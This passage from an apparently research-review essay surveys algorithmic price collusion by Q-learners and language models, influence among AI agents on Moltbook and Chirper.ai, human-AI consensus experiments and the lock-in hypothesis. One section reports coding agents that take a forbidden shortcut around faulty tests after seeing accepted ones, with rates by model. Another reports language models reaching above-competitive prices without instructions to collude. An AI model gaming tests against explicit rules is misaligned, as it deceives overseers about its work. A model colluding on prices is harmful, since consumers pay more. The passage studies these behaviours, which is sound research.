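More simultaneous updating strengthened collusion in all three versions. The version without information shows why. Suppose both algorithms charge a low price and earn little, so the value they assign to that price falls. If they update together, both may switch to the high price at once, earn more and stay there for a while. If only one switches, the other undercuts it, and the one that switched learns that the high price earns little.

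These results complicate the remedy Klein suggests for his market, which is to make firms update simultaneously and stop their algorithms from using past prices. Conjeaud and colleagues found that simultaneous updating allowed algorithms with no information to reach high prices, as long as they explored at a low, constant rate. In Calvano and colleagues' earlier study, algorithms that had no memory and gradually stopped exploring earned only modest extra profits. Whether the remedy works may therefore depend on the exploration schedule.

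High prices also depend on whether an algorithm learns about prices it did not charge. *The Impact of AI Design on Pricing* (Asker, Fershtman and Pakes, 2023) compares algorithms that learn only from the price they charged with algorithms that also calculate what every other price would have earned. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithm Design, and Pricing* (2022), by the same authors, shows that the first kind can arrive at near-monopoly prices and the second at competitive ones. Adding simple economic reasoning to the first kind also changed its prices considerably. In the file-format game, an agent that calculated what A would have earned would discover a large extra reward without ever choosing A.

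A common objection to these simulations has been that the agents learn too slowly. In *Robust Algorithmic Collusion* (2022), Q-learners always needed more than a million rounds to settle and averaged over two million, which is nearly four years at one price a minute. But *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) reports that a more advanced class of algorithms can learn to charge high prices much faster, at least in some runs.

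Language models need no such training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer had models set prices in a similar simulated market. The models quickly reached above-competitive prices without instructions to collude, and small differences in the prompt's wording changed how high prices went. These agents adapt using the record of prices and profits in their context and don't have to fill in a table of values first, so the Q-learning results on exploration do not carry over to them directly.

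### Brief shocks and lasting changes

A forced price cut lasts one period, after which the market is exactly as it was, whereas a permanent tax or subsidy keeps acting, like the standing instruction in the file-format example. Recovery from a brief cut is therefore weak evidence that agents would resist a lasting change.

A few pricing experiments did include lasting changes or differences:

| Change | Source | Result |
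|---|---|---|
| New partner, learning switched off | Lopes de Moraes and De Losso | price index falls from 0.67 to 0.13 |
| New partner, learning continues | Calvano and colleagues | profit index falls from 0.85 to about 0.20, then recovers most of the loss |
| Simultaneous updates become independent | Conjeaud and colleagues | high prices largely disappear |
| One firm has much lower costs from the start | Calvano and colleagues | profit index of 0.71 instead of 0.85 |
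| A competitor repeatedly enters and leaves | Calvano and colleagues | profit index below 0.60 |

The change in timing comes closest to a lasting outside influence on an established pattern. Conjeaud and colleagues let two algorithms with two prices and no information alternate between high and low prices for 100,000 updates, then made their updates permanently independent. The algorithms did not coordinate again and mostly charged the low price. But this was one illustrative run, and the algorithms explored in 20% of their updates, so their high prices were never firmly locked in.

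When the algorithms were paired with new partners, the results depended heavily on whether they kept learning. With learning on, they settled in less than a tenth of the original time, at somewhat lower profits. In the last two rows of the table, the algorithms trained with the cost difference or the changing competitor from the beginning. These results show that high prices can form under those conditions, but not whether an existing agreement would survive if the conditions were introduced suddenly.

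Calvano and colleagues say they did not test persistent cost or demand shocks to a single firm, which a rival could easily mistake for a deliberate price cut. Klein also notes that Q-learning may have to adapt to lasting shifts in cost or demand. Later studies examine less stable markets. Sravon, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *How Market Volatility Shapes Algorithmic Collusion*, compare four kinds of algorithm under demand shocks that persist from one period to the next. *Impact of Price Inflation on Algorithmic Collusion Through Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) examines inflation because most earlier models keep costs and demand constant. *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners* (2026) argues that algorithms in changing markets may have to keep exploring, so the important question is whether high prices survive the constant noise this creates.

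None of the experiments in the table imposes a permanent tax or subsidy on algorithms that have already settled. Such a test would have to leave learning on. A finished Q-learning strategy chooses the next price based only on the last prices, so no tax could change it with learning off.

If an algorithm keeps learning after it stops exploring, the update formula predicts that it will respond differently to a tax and a subsidy. A tax on every sale lowers the algorithm's estimate of what its current price earns, while its estimates for other prices stay at their untaxed level. If the tax is large enough, the algorithm starts trying other prices, and the agreement may break. A subsidy on every sale raises only the estimate for the current price, so the algorithm keeps charging it even if another price would now earn more.

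## What has been seen in systems in use and in groups with people?

On the open platforms studied, AI agents have changed one another's behaviour much less than in closed experiments, and no lasting consensus has appeared. Two recent experiments show clearer influence. In one, coding agents copied a forbidden shortcut from other agents. In the other, people adopted the descriptions used by the AI agents around them.

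### A social network for AI agents

Moltbook, which opened in January 2026, is a discussion site for AI agents modelled on Reddit. People set up the agents, which run on a framework called OpenClaw and wake at intervals to read, post, comment and vote in themed forums. For *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026) collected more than 4 million posts and 19 million comments from the site's first eight months. About 185,000 agents posted or commented. The number of weekly active agents peaked near 124,000 during the launch and then fell by more than 90%.

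Attention on Moltbook follows patterns familiar from human sites. A few posts attract most of the comments, and the rate of new comments falls roughly in inverse proportion to a post's age. Upvotes are an exception, because a post with ten times as many comments has only about six times as many upvotes. These patterns describe how much agents post and where, so they can't show whether agents agree.

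Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, looked at what the agents wrote up to 8 February. They converted each post into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, which let them measure how similar any two posts were. They then tested for influence in several ways:

- They split each agent's posts into an earlier and a later half. On average, the later half was no closer to the site's typical content.
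- They compared an agent's best-scoring and worst-scoring posts with the posts that came next. Agents moved towards what had scored well no more than they appeared to when the researchers shuffled the scores.
- They compared an agent's posts before and after it commented on someone else's post. Its own posts became no more similar to the one it had commented on.

The most influential accounts also changed from day to day. To look for shared knowledge, the researchers published 45 posts asking agents to recommend notable accounts or posts. Only one post received valid recommendations, and those differed from one another. But 30 of the 45 got no comments, perhaps because few agents saw them. The data cover less than two weeks, and a measure of overall meaning could miss agreement on something as narrow as a file format.

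### Sorting or short-lived influence?

Li, Han and colleagues (2026) followed 42 forums for 18 weeks in *Attraction, Not Adaptation*. Posts became significantly more similar to one another in twelve forums and less similar in eight. But agents that stayed active for at least ten weeks did not become more alike in any of the forums that converged.

The researchers attribute the convergence to sorting. On average, a newcomer's first post was more similar to the forum it joined (0.47, on a scale where 1 means the same content) than to a randomly chosen other forum (0.34). Agents with typical posts also stayed slightly longer, 3.7 weeks compared with 3.4. Votes may have helped, but the effect was small. In the fitted formula, a post 0.1 closer to the forum's centre scored only about 3% higher.

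Short-lived influence could produce some of the same results. An agent may read a forum before it first posts there, and if it copies what is in its prompt, its first post will already fit in. The analysis in *What Do AI Agents Talk About?* (2026) suggests that the content in an agent's context when it writes largely shapes what it posts. Comparing an agent's posts over several weeks would miss this influence, because the context keeps changing. The changing context may also explain why Moltbook has no lock-in like that of the closed groups. Agents in those groups saw the same majority every time they revised, whereas a feed of new posts has no fixed majority to follow.

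There is some evidence that agents share norms. *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook* (2026) reports that potentially risky instructions were more likely than others to attract replies that enforced a norm, and interprets this as decentralised social regulation. Shared training is a simpler explanation, because developers train language models to warn about risky actions, so each agent might object without having learned anything from the others. Showing the same posts to agents that had never been on Moltbook would help to distinguish between these explanations.

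An older platform, Chirper.ai, offers better evidence of influence between agents. It resembles X, and its agents ran without direct user control once people had written their descriptions. Fadaei, Moran and Yasseri (2026), in *Gender Dynamics and Homophily in a Social Network of LLM Agents*, analysed a year of activity from May 2023. They had a language model rate each agent's weekly posts from 0 (masculine-coded language) to 100 (feminine-coded). In the first eight weeks, a one-standard-deviation difference between two agents' scores lowered by 17.5% the odds that one would start following the other. Between weeks 33 and 48, agents' scores also moved modestly towards those of the accounts they followed.

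Both sorting and influence occurred on Chirper.ai, but they did not produce a consensus. Scores remained widely spread throughout the year. The platform changed its underlying models around July 2023, which makes comparisons between early and late weeks less reliable.

### How far did people steer Moltbook?

Nobody can verify how independently the agents on Moltbook acted. A security investigation cited by De Marzo, Marin and Garcia found that about 17,000 people controlled the 1.5 million registered accounts, an average of 88 each. According to *When Agents Talk* (2026), people write the configuration files that specify an agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules. Fifty accounts could promote the same idea because one person gave them all the same file.

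In *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026), Ning Li tried to detect more direct human steering from the timing of posts. An agent that wakes on a schedule should post at regular intervals, but a person can tell it to post at any time. For each account, Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by the average gap. Among 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, Li classified the 15.3% with a ratio below 0.5 as autonomous and the 54.8% with a ratio above 1 as human-influenced.

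These figures probably understate autonomy. If an agent wakes every four hours and posts with probability p each time, the ratio is √(1 − p), which is below 0.5 only when p is above three quarters. An agent that posts on half of its wake-ups has a ratio of 0.71 without any human involvement. The site also shut down for 44 hours during the study. If the calculation includes that gap, an agent that otherwise posted exactly every four hours for five days has a ratio of about 1.3 and counts as human-influenced.

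Li uses the shutdown to validate the method. Agents needed new credentials afterwards, and 87.7% of the accounts that posted in the first six hours had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. But Li also reports that the share of regular accounts jumped to 47.9% over the first few days and attributes this to scheduled agents returning before their operators did, which conflicts with the first explanation. *When AI Agents Teach Each Other* (2026) gives a much lower estimate of human steering, 15–20% of active posters, based on posting patterns and profile disclosures.

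The evidence for human direction is stronger for particular episodes. Four accounts wrote 32% of all comments in Li's data, nearly all on one day and often within seconds of one another. Li also traced six widely noticed themes, including a mock religion called Crustafarianism, and none began with a clearly autonomous account. One of them, agents' talk of "my human", came from the platform's suggestions for posts. A theme that appears all over Moltbook may therefore have spread from a few people, or from a file that every agent read.

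### Coding agents and a forbidden shortcut

An experimenter can avoid these problems by controlling what each agent sees. Vaid (2026) did this in 17 pre-registered experiments with coding agents, reported in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*. The total of 20,111 agents includes each agent once for every round it worked. Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that no correct solution could pass. The instructions forbade shortcuts around the tests and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent could obey the rule against shortcuts by submitting correct code that failed the test or by reporting the fault.

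In one experiment, teams of four or sixteen GPT-5.6 Luna agents worked for three rounds. A shared file listed the code that teammates had submitted in the previous round and whether the automatic check had accepted it. Of the agents that saw an accepted shortcut, 94% broke the rule, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

This comparison exaggerates the effect of seeing a colleague's shortcut. In these live teams, chance did not decide who saw one. Some problems may invite shortcuts more than others, and on those problems an agent would be more likely both to see a shortcut and to take one unprompted. In the first round, when the file was still empty, 33% had already broken the rule. A later experiment removed this difficulty by placing shortcuts in the file deliberately:

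| Model | Broke the rule with no accepted shortcut in the file | With one | With three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

The influence is therefore real, and a single example produces most of the effect. In the file-format game, by contrast, one colleague using A changes nothing. A coding agent benefits from learning that a shortcut passes the check, not from matching its colleagues.

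In one experiment, an unattributed code example raised rule-breaking by agents working alone from 4 in 60 to 12 in 60, and attributing it to a colleague made no further difference. Acceptance mattered more than attribution. When the instructions said that code passing the visible tests counts as accepted, 30 of 68 agents broke the rule without having seen any shortcut, compared with 4 of 68 team members who had an empty file and instructions without that sentence. Vaid suggests that acceptance works as permission and that the example also supplies a method. Having a method to copy would explain why 34% of agents still broke the rule after an AI reviewer had rejected nearly all the shortcuts they saw.

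Training also matters. In all 84 trials where it saw an accepted shortcut, Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test. The result may not hold for other tasks or versions, since another experiment that Vaid cites found that Claude Opus 4.7 copied shortcuts far more often than GPT-5.5.

The behaviour also spread through networks of 256 agents, each of which saw the work of six neighbours without acceptance labels. One planted agent took the shortcut in every round. The share of agents breaking the rule rose from 11% in the round after its first shortcut to 30% three rounds later. Of the agents with a rule-breaking neighbour, 44% broke the rule, compared with 2% of the others. The shortcut reached more agents in random networks than in clustered ones (34% compared with 26%), as expected when a single contact is enough to pass it on, but the experiment had little power to detect this difference.

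Warnings from honest colleagues worked best before the check had accepted anything. After a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents copied an unlabelled shortcut, but 82% copied one labelled as accepted. The label was still in the file and could still influence the agents, so this is not hysteresis.

Agents mostly dropped the habit when they lost the context. Agents that had seen an accepted shortcut broke the rule on a new problem 70% of the time in the same conversation, compared with 32% for agents that had started with an empty file. When a fresh agent took over with only the first one's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. In the large networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on a second problem. The experiments therefore show rapid spread but not lock-in. They cover one kind of task, and in most of them Vaid supplied the first shortcut.

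### When people are in the group

In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested how people, who bring different habits to a group, combine with copies of one AI model, which bring nearly the same habits. Groups of 24 described an abstract shape over 40 rounds. In each round, the software paired participants at random without telling them who their partner was. Both partners wrote a description, then saw each other's and a score for how similar the two were. The agents were copies of Qwen2.5-VL-32B, a model that handles images as well as text.

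Chen and colleagues measured consensus by the average similarity of all pairs of final descriptions. The last column adds how many of the pairs joined a person with an agent:

| Agents in the group | People in the group | Consensus strength | Pairs of one person and one agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24 | 0.70 | 0% |
| 3 | 21 | 0.75 | 23% |
| 8 | 16 | 0.53 | 46% |
| 12 | 12 | 0.59 | 52% |
| 18 | 6 | 0.73 | 39% |

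A few agents seemed to help the group agree, but agreement was weaker when agents made up a third or half of the group, and it recovered when they made up three quarters. Part of this pattern can be explained without members influencing one another. If people and agents kept to their own styles, average similarity would be low wherever pairs of one person and one agent were common. With eighteen agents, more than half of all pairs consist of two agents, and the agents already resembled one another before the game began, which would raise the average.

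Shared training therefore explains some of the agreement, but people also adapted to the agents. In groups with eight or more agents, people's descriptions shifted towards the agents' starting point more than the agents' descriptions shifted towards the people's. With three agents, the group's final vocabulary included "rabbit" and "sit", while with eighteen it consisted of words such as "triangle" and "square". The agents had an advantage because they changed their descriptions less from round to round. When the researchers used a smaller, less consistent model for the eight agents, consensus strength rose from 0.53 to 0.73, and the agents had less influence on the content.

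In a questionnaire afterwards, people in the group with eighteen agents agreed less with the final description than people in the group with three. But they were more willing to adopt a description from a partner they thought was an AI than from one they thought was human, by 0.88 points on a five-point scale. In the groups with fewer agents, people preferred descriptions from partners they thought were human. Chen and colleagues conclude that people conformed to what had become common in the group without being persuaded that it was better.

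That conclusion rests on only six people, who took part in a group with eighteen agents. The test of who moved in the 12.5% condition used three agents, the number in one group. If each condition had only one group, the differences between conditions could partly be due to chance. The game also ended after 40 rounds with the agents still present, so nobody knows whether the six people would have gone back to descriptions they liked better.

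### Feedback through training

The agents in these experiments had fixed weights. When developers train a new model on text from people who have been learning from the previous model, a shared belief can persist after any conversation ends. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) propose in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* that this loop can make a population permanently confident in something false. In their account, new evidence is the outside influence, and the population no longer responds to it.

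In their mathematical model, one AI and N − 1 users estimate an unknown number. Each makes a new, imperfect measurement in every round. The AI also learns the users' current beliefs and gives them weight λ₁, and the users learn the AI's belief and give it weight λ₂. A weight of 1 means trusting the other's belief as much as one's own. Nobody allows for the fact that the AI's belief already includes what the users told it, so everyone counts the same evidence repeatedly. The population fails to reach the true value if

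(N − 1) λ₁ λ₂ > 1.

The left-hand side is the factor by which old evidence gains weight each time it passes from the users to the AI and back. With 100 users and both weights at 0.2, the factor is 4. After five round trips, a measurement from the first round counts about a thousand times as much as a new one. If the factor is 1 or less, new measurements eventually outweigh the old ones and everyone reaches the true value.

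The theorem guarantees an error but does not give its size. By a rough calculation for the same 100 users, the final belief is typically off by less than a tenth of the standard deviation of one measurement, because it still averages many people's early measurements. The error would be large only if early evidence misled most users in the same direction. Qiu and colleagues also note that people may trust a source less as the group behind it grows, and that lock-in is countered by fact-checking and by AI having sources of knowledge that do not depend on people.

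They then simulated the loop with language models. A hundred GPT-4.1 Nano agents started with opinions on one of four topics from a Reddit debating forum. In each round, another copy of the model summarised all the opinions, and the agents revised theirs in response. On one topic, the legacy of the US Supreme Court justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, opinions started in two camps and were tightly concentrated after 200 rounds. Yang's test with different starting averages could show whether averaging or a shared prior produced this convergence.

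Qiu and colleagues analyzed WildChat, a collection of conversations between people and GPT models. After new GPT versions came out, the diversity of concepts in users' messages fell suddenly and stayed lower. The researchers interpret this as the first real-world evidence of a feedback loop that reinforces users' beliefs. In some cases diversity rose instead, and they suggest this may be because users were making better use of versatile models.

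The timing alone cannot establish the cause. A new version may attract different users or prompt existing users to bring different tasks. If more users ask for programming help, their messages become less varied even though nobody's beliefs have changed. People would probably absorb a model's views gradually, so a sudden fall in variety at the release date fits a change in how people use the model at least as well as a change in their beliefs. Qiu and colleagues can reply that each new version introduces a batch of newly learned human data all at once, but each version also differs from its predecessor in many other ways. A direct test would be to train two versions that differ only in whether they learned from recent users, randomly assign people to them, and measure those people's beliefs over time.
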